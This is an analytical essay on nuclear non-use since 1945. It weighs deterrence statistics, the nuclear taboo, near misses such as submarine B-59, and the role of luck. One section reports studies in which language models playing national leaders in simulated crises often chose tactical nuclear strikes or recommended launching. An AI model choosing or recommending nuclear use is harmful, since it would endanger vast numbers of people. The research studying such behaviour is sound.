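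Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think the results are mixed because earlier studies overlooked indirect conflict, such as backing opposite sides in another country's war. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight this way. That fits deterrence well, since rivals who fear a direct war have reason to compete through others. But each indirect conflict is also another chance for something to go wrong.

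### Is the long peace unusual?

The absence of another world war may not need a special explanation such as deterrence. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset built the constant-risk model of war in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. He counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset tested whether chance alone could produce this lull by keeping the dates of all 95 wars in the data and redrawing their sizes at random. A lull at least as long and as quiet appeared in 62% of the simulated histories. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

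The 62% is the chance of finding such a lull anywhere in the 181 years. Deterrence theory predicts a lull at a particular time, which is less likely to occur by chance. If 24 large wars were spread at random across those years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10%. This is weak evidence of a real change, and somewhat weaker than the 10% suggests, because people chose the starting date after seeing which years were violent.

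Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and reached a conclusion similar to Clauset's. War deaths are extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous wars account for much of the total. The average can therefore look low in a calm period because no enormous war happened to fall in it. They estimate that the true average death toll for conflicts above a certain size is at least one and a half times the average in the data. Wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, so if they arrive at random, the chance that a gap lasts 60 years or more is 52%. They say the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change.

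Their opponents reply that researchers should look for a change directly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) searched for dates at which the distribution of war sizes shifted, without assuming when the shifts happened or how many there were. It found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s and 1994. A shift around 1950 fits the start of mutual deterrence quite well, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. But it could also mark the end of an exceptionally violent period.

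The statistician Nils Lid Hjort used Clauset's data in a post for the University of Oslo and found that the bloodier wars became smaller after 1965, with a p-value of 0.007. He calculated that p-value as if he had chosen 1965 in advance, but his method had selected the year because it gave the sharpest contrast. A test that did not fix the date gave a p-value of 0.06. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947 onward, but none when it used the raw sizes of wars.

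All these studies include wars in which neither side had nuclear weapons, such as the Iran-Iraq War. Deterrence theory is about nuclear-armed powers, and their record looks more unusual. From 1815 to 1945 the great powers of Europe fought each other in six wars: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the two world wars. At that rate, one every 22 years, the chance of none in the 81 years after 1945 is about 2%. If the Korean War counts as a great-power war because Chinese and American troops fought in it, the chance of one or none is 11%.

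The earlier wars came in clusters, which makes long gaps more likely than this calculation assumes. Still, the longest earlier gap was 43 years, from 1871 to 1914, a little over half as long as the present one. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who was also impressed by the gap before the Crimean War and called its nearly forty years of peace "unparalleled" just after that war had ended it.

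How long the peace must last to be convincing depends on how often we would otherwise expect major wars. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the historical average at one or two "really really big wars" per century and said we would need another 70 to 75 years without one. His estimate is consistent with the rule of three, since at two such wars per century, the chance of going 150 years without one is 5%.

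### Would the peace have held without the bomb?

The political scientist John Mueller accepts that the peace among great powers is real but denies that nuclear weapons caused it. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided a third world war anyway. Both were content with their position after the second and remembered how destructive it had been. Soviet leaders also hoped to spread communism through revolution and subversion, and had little interest in invading Western Europe. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening, but hardly anyone who is content with life would try either.

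Europeans remembered the First World War vividly in 1939 and still went to war, which is an obvious objection to Mueller's argument. Mueller answers that the second war depended on Hitler and would probably not have happened without him. If he is right, the peace depends on no similar leader coming to power. Leaders have also convinced themselves that a conventional war would be short and easy, and Germany did defeat France in six weeks in 1940. It is much harder to believe that about a war against a country with nuclear missiles in submarines. Nuclear weapons therefore probably added to the caution Mueller describes, though nobody can say how much.

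If Mueller is mostly right, the Cold War contained fewer real chances of nuclear use than one would infer from its crises, and we can learn less from the years without use about how well deterrence works under pressure. The outlook would then depend on whether major powers remain content with their position. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine counts against the broader idea that major war in Europe was becoming obsolete, although it was not a war between great powers.

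### Hard cases

Nuclear weapons have not always deterred attacks on the states that have them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when it already had nuclear weapons, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in April 1982. Defenders of deterrence reply that these attacks had limited aims. Egypt and Syria wanted back the land they had lost in 1967, and the Falklands are 8,000 miles from Britain. This is plausible, but it makes deterrence theory hard to test, because almost any attack can be called too limited for deterrence to prevent.

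The 1973 attack may not have looked limited from Israel. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, reports that Defense Minister Moshe Dayan asked to start preparing a nuclear demonstration blast in case one was needed, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Egypt and Syria had no nuclear weapons, but their backer, the Soviet Union, did. Argentina had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against it. Bennett finds no credible public evidence that British leaders considered a nuclear strike.

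Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other. In March 1969, less than five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet and Chinese troops clashed over an island in the Ussuri River. According to Bennett, a KGB official then sounded out the United States about how it would respond to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. China's arsenal was small and vulnerable, so Schelling's argument would lead us to expect that the Soviet Union would be tempted to strike first. It never attacked the facilities, and Waltz could argue that even a few Chinese warheads were enough to deter it. Because the case fits both arguments, it is limited evidence for either.

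In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to drive them out but kept its forces on its own side. Rising Powers Initiative attributes this restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. It rejects the idea that India was worried about its image, since the same government had defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons the year before.

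Nuclear deterrence may have encouraged Pakistan to start the Kargil War as well as helping to keep the war small. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) argues that the stability–instability paradox doesn't fit South Asia. If both sides had been confident that fighting would stay conventional, India could have used its stronger army freely. Instead, Pakistan or its proxies made limited attacks on Indian territory and India refused to retaliate in kind, which suggests that India took the danger of escalation seriously.

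The largest gap in the theory is restraint toward states that could not retaliate. Bennett lists twelve episodes between 1948 and 1973 in which top leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. The likely target had nuclear weapons in only three: the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis and the clash between China and the Soviet Union. The 1973 war is a mixed case, because Israel's opponents had none but the American nuclear alert was a signal to the Soviet Union. The target had none in the other eight, which include episodes in Korea and Vietnam.

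Deterrence can explain why leaders considered nuclear use more often when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain as well why they decided against it every time. Fear that the Soviet Union would retaliate on an ally's behalf may have mattered in some of the eight cases, but not in the Berlin crisis of 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. In *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes that deterrence "has to get credit" but doesn't explain non-use by itself, which seems clearly right for these cases.

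### What deterrence implies for future risk

Where both sides can retaliate, deterrence gives good reason to expect a low risk of nuclear use as long as its conditions hold. That risk shouldn't be expected to fall just because time passes. Another year without nuclear use may lower our estimate of the risk, but it doesn't make submarines harder to find or leaders more careful. Governments can improve the conditions, for example by making command systems safer, or let them deteriorate.

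The record is a poor guide to how often the conditions for deterrence have failed. Suppose that the annual risk of nuclear use is 0.1% when they hold and 5% when they fail, for example because one side thinks it can destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. If they fail in one year out of 20 on average, the overall risk is about 0.35% a year, and nearly three quarters of it comes from those years. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use would then be 76%, compared with 92% if the conditions never failed. That difference is too small to be good evidence either way, so anyone relying on deterrence has to check the arsenals, the warning systems and the leaders directly. Even if all three are sound, they do not protect a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

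## The nuclear taboo as the explanation of non-use

Deterrence doesn't easily explain why nobody since 1945 has used a nuclear weapon against a country that could not retaliate. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that the taboo helps explain this. She claims that without it somebody would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War. She doesn't claim that it is the only reason for non-use, or that it accounts for most of the record.

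### A belief about non-use

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo consists of the belief that first use is wrong, and non-use is the behavior that the belief is supposed to explain. Because the two are different, 81 years of non-use does not by itself prove that the taboo exists. A country can go decades without using nuclear weapons simply because it has no reason to, and a taboo can look strong until someone breaks it.

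The taboo also differs from prudence. A prudent leader rejects a nuclear strike because its disadvantages outweigh its advantages, and would accept one if they didn't, whereas a leader who holds the taboo rejects it without weighing them. A leader who sees nothing wrong with a nuclear strike but fears the outrage of people who do is harder to classify. Tannenwald counts this leader's restraint as an effect of the taboo, because the outrage depends on other people believing that a strike is wrong. That seems fair, but this kind of restraint lasts only as long as leaders expect the outrage.

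T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call the restraint a tradition. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he attributes it to governments deterring themselves, because nuclear weapons have horrendous effects and using them would damage a country's reputation. Paul (2009), in *The tradition of non-use of nuclear weapons*, describes it as an obligation that every nuclear-armed state has respected. A government can make an exception to a tradition when the need is pressing, which is harder with a taboo that its officials won't even discuss. Tannenwald concedes that the prohibition is not yet fully robust, so she and Paul disagree mostly about how strong it is.

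In Tannenwald's history, the taboo grew out of public revulsion at the bomb, which an international protest movement turned into political pressure. Countries without nuclear weapons also argued against the bomb at the United Nations. The United States resisted, because its defense plans relied on being free to use nuclear weapons first. Governments then signed treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of some regions, and the nuclear powers promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each agreement adds a forum where a government would have to defend a nuclear strike, though the agreements don't make every strike illegal. Over time, restraint became a habit, as officials stopped treating nuclear use as an open question and came to see avoiding it as part of how a civilized country behaves.

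### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War

To separate the taboo's effect from deterrence's, Tannenwald studies wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation. She searches the records for officials who call a strike wrong or unthinkable, or who complain that other people's objections limit their options. She starts in 1945, when few officials had such objections. After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombings.

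Attitudes had begun to change by the Korean War, five years later. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that the atomic bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He thought using it would turn world opinion against the United States, even if ordinary bombs could have achieved the same military result. President Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But his top military advisers also had practical reasons for caution. They had few bombs, might need them in Europe, and saw few good targets in Korea. Tannenwald replies that officers who opposed using the bomb tended to see no targets, while those who favored it saw plenty. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether the officers' views on using the bomb shaped their judgment of the targets or the reverse.

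The records from 1953 are more persuasive because they come from people who disliked the taboo. President Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that world opinion made the weapons unusable for the time being. They said this in private meetings, so they were not trying to influence an enemy or voters. The United States also had more than 1,100 bombs by then, so scarcity no longer explained its restraint.

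In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China if the armistice talks broke down, with atomic weapons if necessary. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald argues that the taboo had prevented a casual resort to the bomb and so allowed time for a settlement. That is plausible, but non-use in Korea was also partly due to China's decision to accept terms.

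In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by a country without nuclear weapons and never came close to using its own. McGeorge Bundy recalled that fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with this restraint. American officials did fear a wider war with China, but that can't easily explain how State Department planners responded to Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, in 1965. Cohen described hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or ordinary explosives at the enemy. In one version the nuclear explosion would happen in the United States. The planners opposed all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosion in anger, whatever its effects and wherever it happened.

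Robert McNamara, defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, said in 1997 that the United States had not used nuclear weapons because doing so was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. He denied that world opinion had played any part. Tannenwald finds the denial implausible, but it fits her theory if officials had come to hold the taboo themselves.

She thinks President Nixon did not share these scruples but held back because other people had them. In 1969 his advisers planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on its main supply route, and he cancelled it after huge protests that October. But the protesters opposed the whole war, so the episode is better evidence for the power of an antiwar movement than for a nuclear taboo.

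By the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options against Iraq, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, although his officials hinted to Iraq that he might. Tannenwald takes this as a sign that leaders no longer needed to argue about the taboo. But the American-led coalition could win without nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to use them. She answers that the United States had such good conventional weapons partly because the stigma on nuclear ones had led it to develop alternatives. If she is right, the hard test of the taboo would be a war in which those conventional weapons fail.

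She also points out that the taboo may have made the coalition's conventional attacks easier to accept by focusing people's horror on nuclear weapons. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to a small nuclear blast, and destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, causing many civilian deaths.

All these decisions were American. Tannenwald accepts that a democracy may be an easy case for her theory, because its leaders have to listen to the public. She suggests that Israel and Pakistan may respect the taboo only as a concession to others. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul 1995) lists five cases in which countries without nuclear weapons attacked a nuclear-armed opponent, among them China's intervention in Korea and Iraq's attacks on Israel in 1991. These cases suggest that very different governments have counted on their opponents' nuclear restraint,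 but not that they would show it themselves.

### What the public would accept

If there is a taboo, most people should reject nuclear use even when it would work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested this by asking Americans about an imaginary strike against al-Qaeda. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more likely than conventional ones to destroy the target. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might one day follow against the United States or its allies, and few treated nuclear use as unthinkable.

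*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the experiments that followed. Scott Sagan, Benjamin Valentino and colleagues found similar attitudes when they asked about an imaginary war with Iran and when they surveyed the British, French and Israeli publics. All else being equal, people preferred conventional weapons. They accepted nuclear weapons that worked better, but less readily as expected civilian deaths rose. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the al-Qaeda experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that the norm against targeting civilians significantly constrains opinion. In other experiments, support for nuclear use fell when respondents learned about its disadvantages.

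These results conflict less than one would expect from the debate about them. They are all consistent with a public that dislikes killing civilians but has no absolute rule against using nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the taboo reply that leaders, not survey respondents, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and leaders may think differently. Reid Pauly found that elite players in Cold War wargames worried about being seen as warmongers as well as about retaliation. The reply is a good one for officials with convictions like McNamara's, but it is weaker for Eisenhower and Nixon, because Tannenwald herself argues that public opinion restrained them. If the surveys are right, a president who saw a clear military gain in a nuclear strike might meet less resistance at home than either man feared. Still, an organized minority can hold a president back even when most people would go along with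 him, and surveys of average opinion don't measure that.

### When norms are open to argument

Goddard and Larkin think researchers have relied too much on a choice between rational calculation and moral rules to explain restraint. They distinguish five reasons for restraint and ask what would happen to each if nuclear weapons became small and accurate enough to destroy a target with much less damage around it.

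| Reason for restraint | What leaders respond to | Effect of small, precise nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The scale of destruction in a nuclear war | Use becomes more likely |
| Credibility | The chance that the other side would really retaliate | Use stays unlikely |
| Taboo | A belief that any nuclear use is wrong | Use stays unlikely |
| Protection of civilians | A belief that killing civilians is wrong | Use becomes more likely |
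| Contestation | Arguments about which norms apply | Depends on who wins the argument |

Goddard and Larkin differ from Tannenwald mainly in treating norms as contested. She describes a rule that people absorb and then follow. In their account, leaders and activists argue over which rules apply, look for allies, and use norms to justify what they want to do. The same norm can serve either side. Concern for civilians helped stigmatize nuclear weapons, but someone could also cite it to justify using a small nuclear weapon that would kill fewer people than weeks of conventional bombing. Tannenwald's history includes an early dispute of this kind, between people who judged a weapon by how it was used and people who rejected any nuclear use. The second view won after a struggle, but on Goddard and Larkin's account it could still lose.

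The American war with Iran shows how such an argument could arise, since ordinary bombs probably can't reach Pickaxe Mountain and Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. President Trump's statement that he would not use a nuclear weapon there fits every row of the table. It would be stronger evidence for the taboo if we knew he thought a strike would be wrong, and not just unpopular or unnecessary.

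### Whether the taboo has weakened since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened the worry that restraint is eroding. President Putin has used nuclear threats to deter American and European support for Ukraine, and nearly every nuclear-armed state is modernizing its arsenal. Doreen Horschig and Heather Williams have described the nuclear order as "crumbling". Carpenter takes the opposite view of the taboo in *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (*Foreign Policy*, 2025). She accepts much of the bad news, including the American and Russian withdrawals from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the new interest in nuclear weapons in Saudi Arabia and parts of Europe.

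Most of that news is about who has nuclear weapons and who makes threats with them, whereas the taboo is about using them. The taboo may even make threats more effective, since people find a threat more frightening if they think nuclear use is monstrous. Carpenter's side can also cite the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which declares all nuclear weapons illegal and which 122 states supported. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it is weak evidence about the governments whose restraint matters most.

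Russia's own conduct is better evidence. It has suffered heavy losses in Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, but has not used its own. Fear of how Ukraine's Western backers would respond could explain this restraint as well as the taboo can. Russia's nuclear threats may also weaken the taboo over time. If officials and voters get used to discussing nuclear strikes as an option, they no longer reject them without thinking, which is what distinguishes the taboo from prudence. The taboo may have survived its hardest test since Vietnam, but the war doesn't show that it has grown stronger.

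### Simulated crises without human players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) examined what happens when language models, instead of people, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. The models generally discussed tactical use as a practical matter, but were reluctant to escalate to total war.

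Payne offers two possible explanations. Human restraint may depend on fear and horror that the models lack. Or the taboo may be weaker in humans than it appears, and no crisis has yet tested it enough to show this. One of his results fits the second explanation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with a deadline, when it was running out of time to avoid defeat.

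Payne's simulation can't show whether the inhibition lies in human beings, because no humans played the same games. The rules also sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent action, to imitate accidents, and long games gave players many chances to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models for single decisions in 76 crisis scenarios. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games that long would include it, so repetition could account for much of his result but not all of it.

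*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closer to testing the taboo, because retaliation is impossible. A model advises the only nuclear-armed country in a strategy game, where a nuclear strike guarantees victory. Even when its side was about to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of 30 runs in English. In Japanese it never did, and its reasoning often included moral objections that the instructions didn't mention. This suggests that a model can acquire some of the inhibition through language and culture, even with no memory of 1945 and perhaps no fear.

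The effect was far from general, though, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Claude Sonnet's launch rate also fell to zero in French, so Japan's experience of the bomb is at most part of the reason. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent had to present the choice as a game. Those refusals look more like a taboo than anything in Payne's games.

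### An aging custom and a first breach

If the taboo explains much of the record, the risk of first use may have fallen as the taboo aged, which would be a real Lindy effect. Counting the years without nuclear use can't confirm this. Suppose the annual risk started at 2% and halved every 20 years as the taboo took hold. The chance of 81 years without use would be 57%, the same as with a constant risk of 0.7% a year. But the chance of use in the next decade would be about 1% with the falling risk and 7% with the constant one. To choose between them, we need evidence about how leaders reason, like the evidence Tannenwald collected.

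A single use could undo the custom of non-use, however old. Tannenwald calls the taboo a bright line and says that anyone who crosses it is immediately in a new world. In a survey by Press and colleagues, many people who opposed nuclear use did so to avoid setting a precedent, and that reason would disappear once another country had set one.

If the risk were 0.5% a year while the taboo holds and 5% a year after a breach, the chance of a second use within ten years of the first would be 40%, compared with 5% if the breach changed nothing. We can't determine from the 81 years of non-use which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody breached the taboo in that time.

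A breach might also strengthen the taboo. Revulsion at Hiroshima helped to create it, and revulsion at a new attack could reinforce it, especially if the attacker gained little and suffered severe consequences. The years since Nagasaki show that nuclear use can be followed by decades of non-use. But they are a poor guide to what nine nuclear-armed states would do after one of them had used a nuclear weapon and perhaps won a war with it, because in 1945 only one country had the bomb and there was no custom of non-use to break.

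## Whether non-use was luck

Deterrence and the taboo both explain non-use by something that held leaders back. But since 1945 there have been false alarms, misunderstandings and crises in which that restraint seems to have nearly failed. Weiner (2023) contrasts two readings of these near misses. The usual one is that deterrence fails "safe", because level-headed people or technical safeguards stop a launch when something goes wrong. The other is that the escapes were coincidences.

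Several people who saw nuclear crises from the inside have attributed non-use to luck. *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025) names General George Lee Butler, the last commander of the US Strategic Air Command, and Nikolai Leonov, who was in charge of Cuba at the KGB. McNamara, who was defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, argued until later in life that luck had played no role in it. Their testimony carries weight, but they may not all have meant the same thing by luck.

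### What "lucky" can mean

People call a good outcome lucky if it was improbable beforehand, uncontrolled (it didn't depend on anyone's skill or safeguards), or fragile (it wouldn't have happened if small things had gone differently).

An outcome can be improbable, fragile or uncontrolled without being all three. Most drunk drivers get home, so a safe arrival isn't improbable. But it is fragile if a child was about to step into the road, and largely uncontrolled if the driver was too drunk to brake in time. A surgeon who saves a patient with a one-in-ten chance of survival has achieved something improbable, but through skill.

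Only improbability directly concerns the size of the risk. A fragile outcome can still have been likely, because the small change that would have ruined it may have been very unlikely. An uncontrolled outcome can also have been likely, if the danger was slight to begin with.

### The submarine B-59

One episode of the Cuban missile crisis was probably lucky in one of these senses, partly lucky in another, and not clearly lucky in the remaining one. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines toward Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of October 27, one of them, B-59, had to surface among American forces to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In an account published by the National Security Archive (2022), he described planes 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, powerful searchlights and more than 300 shells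 fired from automatic cannons. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and shocked.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a fuller version in 2012. Savitsky thought war had begun and ordered an urgent dive and the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But he couldn't get below quickly because the signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

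If this is right, the outcome was fragile. With a clear stairway, Savitsky might have been below and giving orders before Arkhipov could stop him. There was little else to stop him. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that special units kept most Soviet warheads in storage at the time, but that ships' crews had custody of the naval ones. Soviet weapons also didn't yet have devices to block unauthorized use.

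Whether the outcome was uncontrolled depends on whose control we mean. Nobody planned the blocked stairway, and the Americans didn't know at the time how close Savitsky had come. But Arkhipov's calm was a form of control, since a senior officer is supposed to notice what a frightened captain has missed, though Arkhipov was aboard only one of the four submarines.

There is no good evidence that the safe outcome was improbable. For the torpedo to explode, Savitsky had to get below, stick to his decision and find a crew willing to carry it out. If there was an even chance that he got below in time, and then a one in five chance of the rest following, the risk was 10%. Those numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who thinks disaster was more likely than not has to defend much higher ones.

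The story is also uncertain. Ketov was not on board, and the members of B-59's crew who confirmed the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did witness it, but he mentioned the dive only as something the captain could have ordered, and said nothing of his own role. He may have been protecting a colleague, since he saw the press reports as an attempt to defame Soviet commanders. The historian Sergey Radchenko (2025), in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the oral history contradictory and endorses another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war from the episode was "exceedingly small". The chance that a single nuclear torpedo would be fired must have been higher than the chance of war.

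### Pelopidas on the illusion of control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has done the most to make luck a serious subject in nuclear scholarship. His 2017 article *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* is about overconfidence in people's ability to manage nuclear crises. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defines nuclear luck and criticizes scholars for neglecting it when political and military leaders have long acknowledged its role.

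His argument starts from the fact that a crisis can end well through good management or luck, and people who see only the outcome tend to credit management. Finding out which it was requires studying what stopped each incident. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, did this for a set of cases and found that individuals had several times averted disaster, often by disobeying protocol. When a weapon stays unused because somebody broke protocol, its non-use isn't evidence that the protocol worked. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, Pelopidas's later research project developed a method for analyzing incidents in which technical failures or breaches of protocol averted a catastrophe.

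Histories of the Cuban crisis have moved closer to his view. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that early accounts, mostly by Kennedy's supporters, presented the crisis as an American victory won by brilliant management. Later research found that it was a dangerous draw that owed much to miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. This matters for policy because a government that thinks skill got its predecessors through 1962 may be more willing to run a similar risk.

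Kalanyos goes further, arguing that luck is by nature unpredictable, so anyone who assigns it a probability has confused it with risk. On this view, even Schelling, who built chance into his theory of threats, was too confident that leaders could limit it. But this weakens the argument from luck. If we can't attach even a rough probability to what might have happened, then "we were lucky" gives us no reason to think the next crisis is more dangerous than we already thought. Deep uncertainty may still be a reason for caution when so much is at stake, but that was already true before anybody studied near misses.

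In 2014, Lewis and Pelopidas concluded that inadvertent use is more likely than most people had thought. Pelopidas has since become more critical of thinking about nuclear risk in terms of probability. In *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, published on OUPblog, he and Kjølv Egeland call the diplomatic agenda of "nuclear risk reduction" a false promise, though they don't object to particular safety measures.

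### Tertrais's reply

In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), the French analyst Bruno Tertrais denies that luck explains the record. He reviewed 37 episodes, 12 of them technical incidents and the rest alleged nuclear crises. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

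Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the same facts. When an officer's judgment prevents a launch, Lewis and Pelopidas see a system that needed an individual to rescue it, while Tertrais counts the officer's prudence as part of the system. It is more useful to ask whether another officer in the same post would have done the same. If nine in ten would have, the incident carried a risk of a launch of up to 10% on either view.

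The false alarm of September 26, 1983, shows how closer inspection can change how much an incident seems to have depended on luck. A Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found no visual confirmation and reported that the alarm was false, and he is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks the danger is somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had probably gone up to the General Staff automatically, as others did with some regularity, and there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. The leadership would probably have done no more than issue a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but doesn't launch anything. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

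If Podvig is right, a less careful officer in Petrov's place would probably not have caused a war. One reason is that Soviet operators knew their warning system was unreliable, so they tended to disbelieve it.

Another famous case also now seems less serious than it first did. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to consult his commanders. Podvig reports that no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed this, and that someone may only have shown Yeltsin how the suitcase worked, a day after the launch.

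In a less famous incident in the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized the mistake, and that one obeyed the order. The incident comes closer to an experiment because many centers received the same false order. It is good evidence that control did not depend on one unusually sensible officer, although the order was only to raise readiness.

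But closer study sometimes makes a near miss look more dangerous. Bennett writes that research on the Cuban crisis and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, revealed much higher risks than top leaders had understood at the time. Podvig's reassurance also applies mainly to false alarms under a policy of waiting for explosions. It doesn't cover a submarine captain with a nuclear torpedo and no way to ask Moscow whether war had begun.

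### What each side has to establish

Pelopidas can make his main point with one well-documented case. If B-59 happened roughly as Ketov said, then government control does not fully explain non-use in 1962. Pelopidas says we have avoided unwanted explosions thanks to luck *as well as* deterrence, which is a modest claim and probably true. But to show that the risk was high, he would need to establish how many incidents were serious and how likely each was to end in nuclear use.

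Tertrais has a harder task, because a few exceptions could outweigh all the other episodes on his list. Suppose 36 of his 37 episodes each had a 0.1% chance of ending in nuclear use and the other had a one in three chance. Nuclear use would have been "very distant" in almost every episode, and he would be right about how leaders usually behave. Yet the chance of at least one use would have been 36%, nearly all of it from that one episode.

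He also can't rely on the fact that all 37 episodes ended safely. With 95% confidence, that limits the average risk per episode to about 7.8%. Spread over 81 years, this is an upper bound of 3.6% a year, the same as the bound calculated from the years of non-use alone. His case has to rest on what happened during the episodes, especially the worst few.

### How much luck the quiet run allows

The strongest claim about luck is that the whole record was improbable, because the risk was high every year and we kept escaping. The 81 quiet years are evidence against this. Take the bag of three coins again, but replace the 10% coin with a 5% one and treat each coin as a possible world:

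| Annual risk | Weight before | Weight after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 67% |
| 1% | 33.3% | 32% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 1% |

The mean annual risk falls from about 2% to about 0.4%. If the annual risk was 5%, we should have expected about four nuclear attacks since 1945, so anyone who thinks the risk was that high must believe that we have been extremely lucky. At 1%, the chance of avoiding an attack was about even, and at 0.1% we needed hardly any luck.

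This calculation doesn't refute Pelopidas, because it says nothing about whether outcomes were controlled or fragile. In the 0.1% world there could still have been a night when a blocked stairway made the difference. But it does limit what we can infer from such nights. To cancel the 59 to 1 by which the quiet run favors 0.1% over 5%, the evidence from near misses would have to be 59 times as likely in the 5% world as in the 0.1% world. (Survival selection would lower that figure only if nuclear use usually left few survivors.)

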